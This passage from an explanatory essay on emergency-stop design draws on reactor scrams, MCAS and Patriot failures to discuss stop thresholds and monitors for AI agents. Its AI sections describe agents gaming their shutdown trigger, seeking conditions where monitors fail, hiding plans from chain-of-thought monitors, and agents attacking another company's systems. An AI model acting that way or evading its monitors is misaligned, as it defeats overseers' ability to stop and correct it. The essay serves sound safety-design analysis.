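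This one-way override works like the minimum-savings rule that Amador and colleagues derived. Letting operators cancel shutdowns as well as start them could make the system far worse. Suppose that an automatic system misses 1 emergency in 1,000 and that operators, acting independently, miss 1 in 10. If either can start a shutdown, the plant misses only 1 emergency in 10,000. If operators can also cancel shutdowns, and wrongly cancel 1 correct shutdown in 100, the plant misses about 1 emergency in 100, a hundred times as many.

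The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows that mistakenly overriding an automatic safety system can lead to serious damage. The reactor shut down automatically, and emergency cooling pumps started after a valve stuck open. Operators then cut back the pumps because a misleading water-level reading suggested that the cooling system was too full, and part of the core melted.

A one-way override adds the operators' false stops to the machine's. Operators may also have to let a safety action continue when they rightly suspect a false signal, because the action counts as "correct" if the system is responding properly to the signal it receives. That is acceptable for a scram because a false one usually does little harm, but it would be much harder to accept for an active intervention.

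### Two breakers with the same fault

On 22 February 1983, operators were starting up the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey and had reached 20% power when an electrical problem disrupted the plant. Water in the steam generators fell low enough to trigger an automatic scram, but neither breaker opened. The operators saw the level dropping fast and scrammed the reactor by hand about 3 seconds after the automatic system had failed, according to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis of how close the plant came to an accident. Investigators concentrated on the manual scram and didn't notice that the breakers had failed, and the plant started up again with the same ones.

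On 25 February, at 12% power, both breakers failed again. Operators scrammed the reactor by hand after 25 seconds, according to the same account, or about 30 seconds, according to the NRC's *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*. No one discovered the first failure until after this second one.

The latch in each breaker's undervoltage device had stuck, so removing the current did not open the breaker. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes this to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The two breakers were supposed to back each other up, but they contained the same device and had received the same poor maintenance. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent safeguards together. Other plants had already reported failures of one breaker in a pair, and the NRC had issued two bulletins and a circular about closely related problems between 1977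 and 1981.

The operators at Salem shut the reactor down by hand in seconds, far faster than assumed under a 30-minute rule. This worked because the manual switch also sent current to the shunt coils, which the automatic system did not use at the time. If the switch had worked only through the undervoltage devices, it would have had no effect, however quickly the operators acted.

The NRC therefore required plants of this type to connect the automatic system to the shunt coils as well, and to test each of the two ways of opening a breaker separately. It also required plants to analyse unplanned shutdowns before restarting, because a successful manual shutdown had hidden the failure of the automatic one.

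The NRC's accident analysis put the chance of core damage at about 2.3 in 1,000 for each event. It assumed a 1 in 10 chance that operators would fail to scram the reactor by hand. The estimate may be somewhat high because the model did not account for the reactor's low power.

### How much the operator adds

Eide and colleagues studied how the Westinghouse system performed from 1984 to 1995, after these changes. Reactors of this type had 1,845 unplanned scrams in that period, and the protection system never failed completely. The record begins just after the serious failure at Salem, so it covers only a design that engineers had already corrected.

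Even this many successes are too few to show that failure is extremely rare. From these successes alone, a standard statistical method that counts zero failures as half a failure gives an estimate of about 2.7 failures in 10,000 demands. To get a more realistic figure, the researchers reviewed about 15,000 records of trouble with individual components and used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that would defeat the whole system. They estimated that without any help from operators, the system would fail 2.2 times in 100,000 demands, with a plausible range from about 0.6 to 5.7.

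Common-cause failures account for about 95% of that figure. The largest contribution comes from a pair of electronic cards, one in each train, that cut the current to the undervoltage coils. A single card fails in about 3.4 of every 10,000 demands. If the cards failed independently, both would fail about once in 9 million demands. The study's estimate is once in 100,000, nearly ninety times as often, and this joint failure makes up 46% of the total. Adding a second identical card therefore helps much less than multiplying the probabilities would suggest.

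The researchers inferred the estimate for the cards partly from how often other components in the protection system had failed together. Both cards had failed together only once, in 1989, during maintenance on a reactor that was already shut down, and the researchers left that event out of their main calculation.

When Eide and colleagues included manual scrams, the estimated failure rate fell by about 75%, to 5.5 in a million. The improvement varies greatly between parts of the system. In failures per million demands, rounded, the estimates are:

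| Where the failure occurs | Without operators | With operators |
|---|---|---|
| Logic trains | 13 | 0.13 |
| Sensors and channels | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Breakers | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Control rods | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Whole system | 22 | 5.5 |

Operators prevent almost all the shutdown failures that faults in the logic trains would otherwise cause, because the manual switch bypasses the cards. They prevent half of those caused by faults in the channels. They cannot help if both breakers jam or too many rods stick, because a manual scram depends on the same breakers and rods.

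To get these figures, the researchers assumed that operators would fail to act 1% of the time if the control room displayed the trip signals, and 50% if most of those signals had failed too. The Salem analysis used 10%. Using 10% instead of 1% for the logic trains raises the total to about 6.7 in a million, but operators still cut the failure rate by about 70%. Operators can therefore be much less reliable than the researchers assumed and still help, as long as they can see that something is wrong and have a separate way to act on it.

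### The price of a false scram

NRC staff have tracked scrams in a public dashboard since 2011. *Operating Reactor Scrams*, the industry website NukeWorker's tally of NRC reports, lists 779 scrams up to 10 November 2026. The automatic system started 464 of them and operators started 315, or about 40%, so manual scrams are a routine part of running reactors. The yearly total peaked at 69 in 2013 and averaged 41 over the last five full years. There were 19 in 2026 up to 10 November.

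These totals don't separate false stops from justified ones. In *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012) reviewed 383 US scrams between January 2007 and July 2012 and identified 96 that a better system or procedure might have prevented. The protection system itself caused 16, about 4% of all 383. Problems controlling the water supply to the reactor or its steam generators caused 26. A scram after a pump or valve fails may be avoidable, but the trigger is responding to a real disturbance.

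Most of the 16 happened during maintenance or testing. In eight cases, technicians had tripped one channel for a test while a component elsewhere had failed, and the two together produced enough votes for a scram. Quinn and colleagues suggest that plants might be able to test much less often. That would prevent some false stops, but a hidden fault like Salem's could go unnoticed for longer.

By one estimate, a plant needs about two days after a shutdown before it can supply electricity again. NukeWorker gives an average of about 11 days to return to 95% power over the past five years, but that covers all emergency shutdowns, including those after which the plant needed repairs. Recovery from a shutdown caused by a false alarm probably takes closer to two days. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, two days offline means 48,000 megawatt-hours of lost electricity, worth about $1.9 million at an assumed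 price of $40 per megawatt-hour.

Scrams also cause wear. Metal parts expand and contract as the temperature changes, which can start cracks or make them grow. *Nuclear Plant Lifetimes* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes a US plant designed for 400 shutdowns from full power over 40 years. At the recent rate, an average US reactor has less than one scram every two years, or fewer than 20 in 40 years. Engineers also calculate the wear on each component separately, because the same change in temperature strains some parts much more than others. A plant can exceed its planned number of shutdowns if these calculations show that its components still have a safety margin.

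The lost income and metal fatigue from a false scram are therefore modest next to a melted core. But a false scram can also reduce safety. The research institute EPRI notes that unplanned scrams can disturb the electricity grid and make a plant more likely to lose the outside power that runs equipment such as cooling pumps.

### Applying the design to AI

Several features of reactor protection would also make sense for AI agents. An agent's access to other systems could expire every few minutes unless a monitoring program renewed it. If the monitor crashed, the agent would lose its access, much as control rods fall when the power fails. Overrides could also be one-way, so that staff could pause an agent whenever they were worried but could not cancel an automatic pause while the alarm continued.

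Salem is a warning against sending the manual and automatic stops through the same equipment. If both rely on one program to revoke an agent's credentials, a fault in that program disables both. Two monitors built on the same AI model could also miss the same danger, just as Salem's two identical breakers failed together. Software has already raised this problem in nuclear plants. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) cites a review of 97 digital equipment events from 2005 to 2015, 18 of them confirmed or possible common-cause failures. It concludes that the records are still too incomplete for routine estimates of how reliable digital components are.

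Comparing the time available with the time people need also makes sense for AI, but it requires knowing how much time is available, which may be only seconds if an agent is deleting a database. ONR's 30 minutes is how long a plant must survive without human help, whereas OpenAI's 30 minutes is how long staff have to assess an alarm while the agent may still be running.

Reactor engineers can set their deadlines because they understand the physics. They can calculate how fast pressure will rise after a pipe breaks, and the same calculation will hold next year. Nobody can make a comparable calculation of how quickly an AI agent could cause harm through systems its developers didn't expect it to reach. Developers also replace models often, so a long record of safe stops with one model is weaker evidence about the next model than a record of 1,845 scrams is about a standard reactor design.

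A reactor does not adapt to its shutdown trigger, but an AI agent might game its trigger if it can recognise the monitoring and has learned that being stopped prevents it from finishing a task. The Westinghouse failure rate rests on the assumption that breakdowns are accidental, which is reasonable for worn latches and faulty cards. But an agent could seek out the rare conditions in which its monitor fails, and the monitor's failure rate on ordinary tasks would then be a poor guide to the danger.

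## Setting the threshold: false stops against missed emergencies

Like a pressure sensor, a monitor watching an AI agent can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. The trigger's designer therefore has to decide how likely the danger must be before the system stops.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, given the signal. L is the harm that stopping would prevent if it is real, and C is the cost of stopping, which the operator pays either way. On average, stopping is worthwhile if

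p × L > C

The operator should therefore stop once p exceeds C/L. If a stop costs $1 million and could prevent $20 million of harm, any chance of danger above 5% justifies stopping.

Doctors use the same reasoning when they decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with cancer. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable, but they want to be almost certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give the classic medical rule that doctors should treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For an emergency stop, B is L − C and H is C, so the formula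 again gives C/L.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome twice. Suppose an agent that tries to delete a database succeeds half the time. A designer can treat any attempt as the danger and halve the expected harm, or treat only a successful deletion as the danger and halve the probability. Doing both would make the stop look half as valuable as it is.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

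Suppose that danger is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks, and that a detector catches 95% of dangers and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe checks. In a million checks, it catches 95 of the 100 dangers and flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 safe checks. Only 95 of roughly 1,095 stops, or 8.7%, are correct, so stopping at every flag is worthwhile only if a correct stop prevents more than about 11.5 times the harm that any stop causes.

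The detector is accurate, but safe checks are so common that even a small error rate produces many false stops. The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often danger is present before anyone looks at the signal:

| Danger is present in | Stops that are right | Harm avoided must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 checks | 49% | 2.1 times the cost of a stop |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% | 11.5 times |
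| 1 in 100,000 | 0.94% | 106 times |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.095% | 1,054 times |

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this reasoning to software that detects break-ins on computer networks and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits its performance. The same is true here. Catching every danger would raise the share of correct stops only from 8.7% to 9.1%, whereas cutting false alarms from 0.1% to 0.01% of safe checks would raise it to 49%.

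The 8.7% is an average over all stops, but a designer deciding whether to lower the threshold needs to know what share of the extra stops would be right. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 99 of the 100 dangers but flag 1% of safe checks. About 1% of all stops would then be right, so the detector would still be better than nothing if the harm avoided by catching a danger were more than about 102 times the cost of a stop. But lowering the threshold would catch only 4 more dangers and add about 9,000 false stops. That is worthwhile only if the harm is more than about 2,250 times the cost, so at 500 times the cost the designer should keep the higher threshold.

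### Letting several sensors vote

Several sensors can reduce both kinds of error if the system stops only when enough of them agree, as in the two-of-four vote used in reactors. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm in 1% of safe checks and misses 5% of dangers, and that the sensors fail independently. With three sensors and a rule that any two can cause a stop, a false stop requires at least two false alarms at once:

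3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.030%

With four sensors and the same two votes required, the system misses a danger only if at least three sensors miss it:

4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.048%

The last column below drops the assumption that the sensors always miss dangers independently:

| The system stops if | False stops | Missed dangers, independent sensors | Missed dangers, a tenth of misses shared |
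|---|---|---|---|
| A single sensor fires | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of three fires | 2.97% | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| Two of three fire | 0.030% | 0.725% | 1.09% |
| Two of four fire | 0.059% | 0.048% | 0.54% |

Which vote is best depends on L, the harm a stop avoids, and C, the cost of a stop. Suppose danger is present in 1 of 10,000 checks and the sensors are independent. Adding a fourth sensor to a two-of-three vote is then worthwhile if L is more than about 435 times C, leaving aside the price of the sensor. Letting any one of three sensors stop the system, instead of requiring two, is worthwhile only if L is more than about 41,000 times C.

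Suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses are common-cause failures, such as those from a calibration error that affects all four sensors. All four then miss 0.5% of dangers together, and each misses about another 4.5% by itself. Separate misses make the two-of-four vote fail for only about 0.035% of dangers, so the shared cause accounts for more than 90% of the total. The system now misses eleven times as many dangers as it would with independent sensors.

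Adding more sensors with the same weakness can't bring the miss rate below 0.5%. Halving the shared portion of the miss rate would reduce the total from 0.54% to about 0.29%. A designer who can afford only one improvement is usually better off adding a sensor that fails for different reasons, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

### How accurate AI monitors are

For AI agents, the detector is often another AI model that rates how suspicious an agent's actions look. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested such monitors on records of agents that had cheated on tasks or deliberately underperformed. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless runs, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad ones. At that threshold, about 94% of alarms would be correct if half of all runs were bad, but only about 1 in 600 would be correct if 1 run in 10,000 were bad. METR considers such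 monitors useful if people have time to review some false alarms, but sees much room for improvement where very few false alarms are acceptable.

False-alarm rates vary widely between monitors. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that monitors reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, often flagged harmless reasoning. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) tested monitors on the related task of spotting faulty reasoning. On 193 samples without errors, false-alarm rates ranged from about 1% to 84%. The 1% rate came from two false alarms, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to almost 4%. Testers would need about 3,000 safe examples with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that a monitor's rate is below 0.1%.

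The share of dangers caught is also hard to measure, because developers have few real attacks to test on and use invented ones instead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. In the earlier example, with the false-alarm rate still at 0.1%, moving from the lowest miss rate to the highest would reduce the share of correct stops only from about 9% to 7%, but it would multiply missed emergencies by more than 100.

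An alarm can also be right but too late. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor setups on about 6,200 records of agents at work. In some records, a user had split a harmful job into innocent-looking requests, and in others, a web page or email contained hidden instructions for the agent. Given one harmful and one harmless record, monitors that judged the agent's actions rated the harmful one as more suspicious at least 95% of the time. But when a user had split up the job, all the monitors were poor at raising their first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the job. An alarm raised after the job is complete may help investigators, but it counts as a miss for an emergency stop.

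Even a good measurement may not stay valid for long. AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

### What the formula needs and AI lacks

None of these tests shows how common dangerous behaviour is in ordinary use. Pramod and colleagues deliberately made half of the split-up jobs in their main set harmful, and METR warns that the frequency of bad runs in its collection is not a meaningful base rate.

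OpenAI has better evidence. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real session triggered the highest level. If the monitor never missed a serious case, finding none in 10 million sessions would put the rate below about 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. If it caught only half of serious cases, that limit would rise to about 6 in 10 million. If it could not detect a certain kind of misbehaviour at all, the absence of alerts could not be used to estimate how common that kind is.

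The figure also applies only to the work that OpenAI monitored. The agents that attacked another company's systems in July 2026 were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on them. A base rate from routine coding would have been a poor guide to the behavior of agents with fewer safeguards and a task that rewarded breaking into systems.

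Independent detectors are also hard to find. In results reported by Axios, Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times each. The monitoring caught 8 of them every time and never caught 20, so it caught at least 23% of attacks in an average trial. If its misses had been random, at most about 3 of the 40 attacks would have gone undetected in all ten trials. Running the same monitor again is therefore a weak substitute for using a different one.

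Using different models may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the wrong models tended to choose the same answer and could outvote those that were right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If the errors are similar in size, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the typical error by about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent.

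It is less clear whether buying monitors from different developers solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were more accurate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families. These studies concern exam questions, forecasts and estimates, so they don't measure what share of missed attacks two monitors would have in common, but they do make a tenth look optimistic.

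Monitors can also share a weakness because they read the same evidence, and many rely on the agent's chain of thought. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent. If an agent can plan an attack without writing the plan down, every monitor that depends on the written reasoning may miss it. A monitor that looks only at network traffic would not share this weakness, though it could fail for other reasons.

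The formula also needs a value for the harm, and people can disagree about this even when they agree on the probabilities. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for how heavily a patient weighs the harm of treatment against the harm of the disease, so two patients with the same test result can reasonably make different choices. With AI, the person who decides may not be the person harmed. Suppose an alarm has an 8.7% chance of being right and a stop costs a company $1 million. If the danger is real and the system keeps running, the company will lose $8 million and other people will lose $50 million. Counting only its own losses, the company expects a stop to save about $0.7 million, which is less than the stop costs, so it continues. Counting everyone's losses, the expected saving is about $5 million, which makes the stop worthwhile. A regulator and a company could therefore use the same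 monitor and formula but set very different thresholds.

### When the harm can't be undone

If a missed emergency could kill people or let an AI system escape control permanently, there is a strong case for a low threshold. The harm would be so much greater than that of a temporary stop that even a small probability of it justifies stopping. A threshold that is too low is also easier to correct than one that is too high. Designers can raise it if they see too many false stops, but they may not discover that it is too high until a disaster happens.

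In earthquake warning, a threshold that looks cautious can still miss many emergencies. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, simulated 10 million earthquakes and an ideal warning system that immediately receives each one's size and location. Even with that information, the shaking at any particular place typically differs from the prediction by about a factor of two. The system sent an alert whenever it predicted shaking strong enough to do damage. For very strong shaking, 63% of the outcomes were missed alerts, 25% were correct alerts and the rest were false alerts. Most of the damaging shaking came from earthquakes for which the system had predicted weaker shaking, because small or distant earthquakes are so common.

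Waiting until damage is expected means requiring a probability of at least 50%. Under the stopping rule, that threshold suits only someone for whom the harm avoided would be twice the loss from reacting. Minson and colleagues found that users who can tolerate false alerts do best with a much lower threshold, even though most of their alerts will then be unnecessary.

The argument for a low threshold has limits. With the detector in the base-rate example, about 1 in 200,000 checks that raise no alarm still misses a danger. If missing a danger would do more than 200,000 times as much harm as stopping, the operator should stop even without an alarm. Adjusting the threshold can't help then, and the operator has to decide whether to run the system at all.

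Very large harms also make the answer depend on probabilities that nobody can measure. If a stop costs $1 million and the possible harm is $1 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of that harm is enough to justify stopping. A test on a few thousand records can't distinguish that chance from one in 100 million, at which stopping would cost far more than the expected harm. Anyone who wants a system stopped can then justify it by assuming a large enough harm.

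Stopping can do irreversible harm too, for example if patients depend on the system. Let q be the probability that a stop itself causes a disaster as bad as the one it is meant to prevent, and c the ordinary cost of stopping. The total cost is then c + qL, and stopping is worthwhile only if

p > c/L + q

As L grows, c/L shrinks towards zero but q stays the same. If 1 stop in 1,000 would cause a comparable disaster, the danger has to be at least 0.1% likely to justify a stop, however terrible it is. A threshold that is too low can also cause missed emergencies, because people start to ignore the alarms.

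A low threshold is therefore easiest to justify for a stop that leaves everything else running. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes a monitor that can automatically stop a single conversation. A false stop there interrupts one task, though the developer has no general way to resume the conversation. By contrast, OpenAI put its largest planned training run of one type on hold after the July attack, and reports that its response as a whole brought significant costs and delays. A company could reasonably pause one agent at a probability of danger far too low to justify halting its whole research programme. But the conversation monitor doesn't hold up the agent's actions while it checks them, so the harmful action may already be complete when the stop arrives. That reduces L and weakens the case for a low threshold, unless the monitor becomes fast enough to check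 each action before the agent takes it.

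## Guarding against bad data: Boeing's MCAS and the Patriot missile

A false reading can cross even a carefully chosen threshold. In the original Boeing 737 MAX airliner, one faulty sensor could make a flight-control system called MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, which led to two crashes. The Patriot, a US missile defence system, failed to fire at an incoming missile in 1991 and shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 after mistaking them for missiles. Because these systems steered a plane or fired missiles, their mistakes did more harm than a false shutdown usually would, but they show how bad data can defeat an automatic trigger.

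### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. If this angle, called the angle of attack, grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

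According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, MCAS moved the stabiliser when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted, and the angle of attack passed a threshold that depended on speed. The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either one was enough. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still too high 5 seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

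That is reasonable if the angle really is too high. But a broken sensor can keep showing a high angle whatever the plane does, and then each correction by the pilots only starts another 5-second countdown.

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic", and this classification determined how strict the safety requirements were. The classification depended on pilots noticing the stabiliser's movement and correcting it promptly. ThePrint reports that Boeing assumed they would recognise a failure within one second and react within three more. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate a broken sensor, so they never faced the other alarms that a broken sensor sets off.

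### Two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left sensor reading about 21° higher than its right, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. About two minutes after take-off, the flaps finished retracting and the stabiliser moved nose-down for about 10 seconds. The captain corrected this, but the plane lost about 600 feet.

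The crew then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS from operating, and retracted them about two minutes later. Over the next five and a half minutes, MCAS activated 22 times. The captain kept countering it while the first officer looked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed and read it aloud. That was a sensible response to the displays, but a different checklist covered a stabiliser that moves by itself. The captain then handed control to the first officer, and six seconds later the stabiliser moved nose-down again for 8 seconds. The NTSB reports that the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

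Partial corrections are dangerous because the shortfalls add up. The first movement on this flight lowered the stabiliser setting by 2.3 units. If a pilot restored only 1.8 units after each such movement, the setting would be 2.5 units too low after five rounds, which is worse than one full movement with no correction.

A different crew had flown the same plane with the same fault the day before and landed safely. They cut power to the stabiliser motor with two switches and adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. According to ThePrint, they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and halt MCAS, 55 times as long as Boeing had assumed. Afterwards the captain reported the disagreeing speeds and altitudes but not the stall warning or using the cutout switches. The crew's successful rescue left the dangerous fault in place, as a manual rescue had at the Salem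 reactor.

The flight manual and training had not mentioned MCAS. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) reported that the Indonesian investigators also found maintenance problems and pilot errors. But a design that is safe only when maintenance and piloting are good offers little protection when it is needed.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The *Preliminary Report* (2019) by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau describes a similar beginning, with a false angle reading and a stall warning shortly after take-off. The left sensor showed 74.5°, 59.2° more than the right. The stabiliser moved nose-down for 9 seconds, and the captain only partly corrected it. After a second movement, the crew used the cutout switches, as the Lion Air crew had done the day before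 its crash. A third MCAS command then had no effect.

But by then the stabiliser was already pushing the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to fly level. They also couldn't move the stabiliser by hand. The recorder shows two brief electric corrections about half a minute before impact, which suggests that someone had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the plane dived. All 157 people on board died.

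Investigators disagree about this crash. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* summarises the Ethiopian conclusion that the crew could not have recovered without a suitable procedure or training. The NTSB objects that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every MAX operator four months earlier, and says the sensor failed because something hit it, most likely a bird. In both accounts, a single sensor failure started the chain of events, and the crew found the right switches but still could not save the plane.

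### What the redesign fixed

Regulators grounded the MAX, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) made new software and procedures a condition of flying it again. Aviation Today (2020) and a statement by Boeing describe three main changes to MCAS:

| Original design | New design | What the change prevents |
|---|---|---|
| A high reading from one sensor is enough | MCAS compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by at least 5.5° for a set time | One broken sensor causing repeated nose-down movements |
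| MCAS can activate again 5 seconds after each correction | It activates once, and not again until the measured angle has returned to normal | A contest between pilots and software in which small shortfalls add up |
| Movements can add up until pilots struggle to hold the nose up | Each movement has a limit, and pilots can overcome it with the control column | Loss of control after a false activation |

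The sensors differed by about 21° on the Lion Air flight and 59° on the Ethiopian one, so the comparison alone would have switched MCAS off on both. The other two changes matter if the comparison fails, for example because both sensors are wrong in the same way. With only two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't tell which sensor is wrong, so it has to switch MCAS off. That is acceptable because pilots can fly the plane without MCAS, which improves its handling.

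The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* also lists a requirement for an alert that tells pilots when the two sensors disagree. On the Lion Air flight, the bad angle reading had set off warnings about speed and altitude, and the crew had to work out the cause themselves.

### How Patriot classifies targets

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes.

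Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a Cold War system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there during a nuclear war would have been hostile, and a mistaken shot would have mattered little. Patriot operates lower, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, so the same level of automation carries far more risk.

The computer classifies an object by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an electronic identification signal called "identification friend or foe" (IFF). A correct reply marks an aircraft as friendly. The lack of a reply counts towards a hostile classification, even though a friendly aircraft with broken equipment also fails to reply.

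### Two aircraft lost in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. It appeared to be coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, got no reply, and fired, killing the plane's pilot and navigator.

The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The classification criteria were also very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to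 have.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

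The crew were therefore a much weaker safeguard than they seem. The missing IFF reply contributed to the wrong classification, and it was also most of the evidence the crew had for checking it. US investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Hawley recounts that after this loss, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. On 2 April, a false missile track appeared, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no real target to intercept, the missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

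The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, based on a summary by US Central Command. Two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, each one's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch. The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire, but in both the second look failed to catch the mistake. If Hawley is right about the interference, the matching reports may have had a common cause, in which case the operators were wrong to treat them as independent confirmation.

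The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, pointed out that real targets were rare. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. The two mistaken shootdowns were only about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they made up 18% of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts. Similarly, even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms when danger is rare.

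The automatic mode also had a benefit. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of those missiles did any damage. The board still recommended giving operators more control. The Air Force went further and took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of combat, since there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction would have done.

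Hawley accepts that automation is necessary against a large missile attack, but doubts that people can supervise it reliably. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Patriot crews trained mainly on rote drills, and Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. An approval button would change little if the operator has no independent evidence and has learned to trust the computer.

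### A missed missile at Dhahran

Patriot had failed in the opposite way on 25 February 1991, when an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 US soldiers. The Patriot battery responsible for defending the area never fired at the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, traces this failure to the computer's clock.

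After detecting a possible Scud, the system calculated where the missile should appear next and ignored everything outside that area. The calculation used the time since the computer had started, which the clock counted in tenths of a second. Converting that count into seconds introduced a tiny error, because the computer could store only 24 binary digits, and the error grew as long as the system kept running:

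| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the Patriot's search area shifted far enough for the system to lose an incoming Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar was searching the wrong area when the missile arrived.

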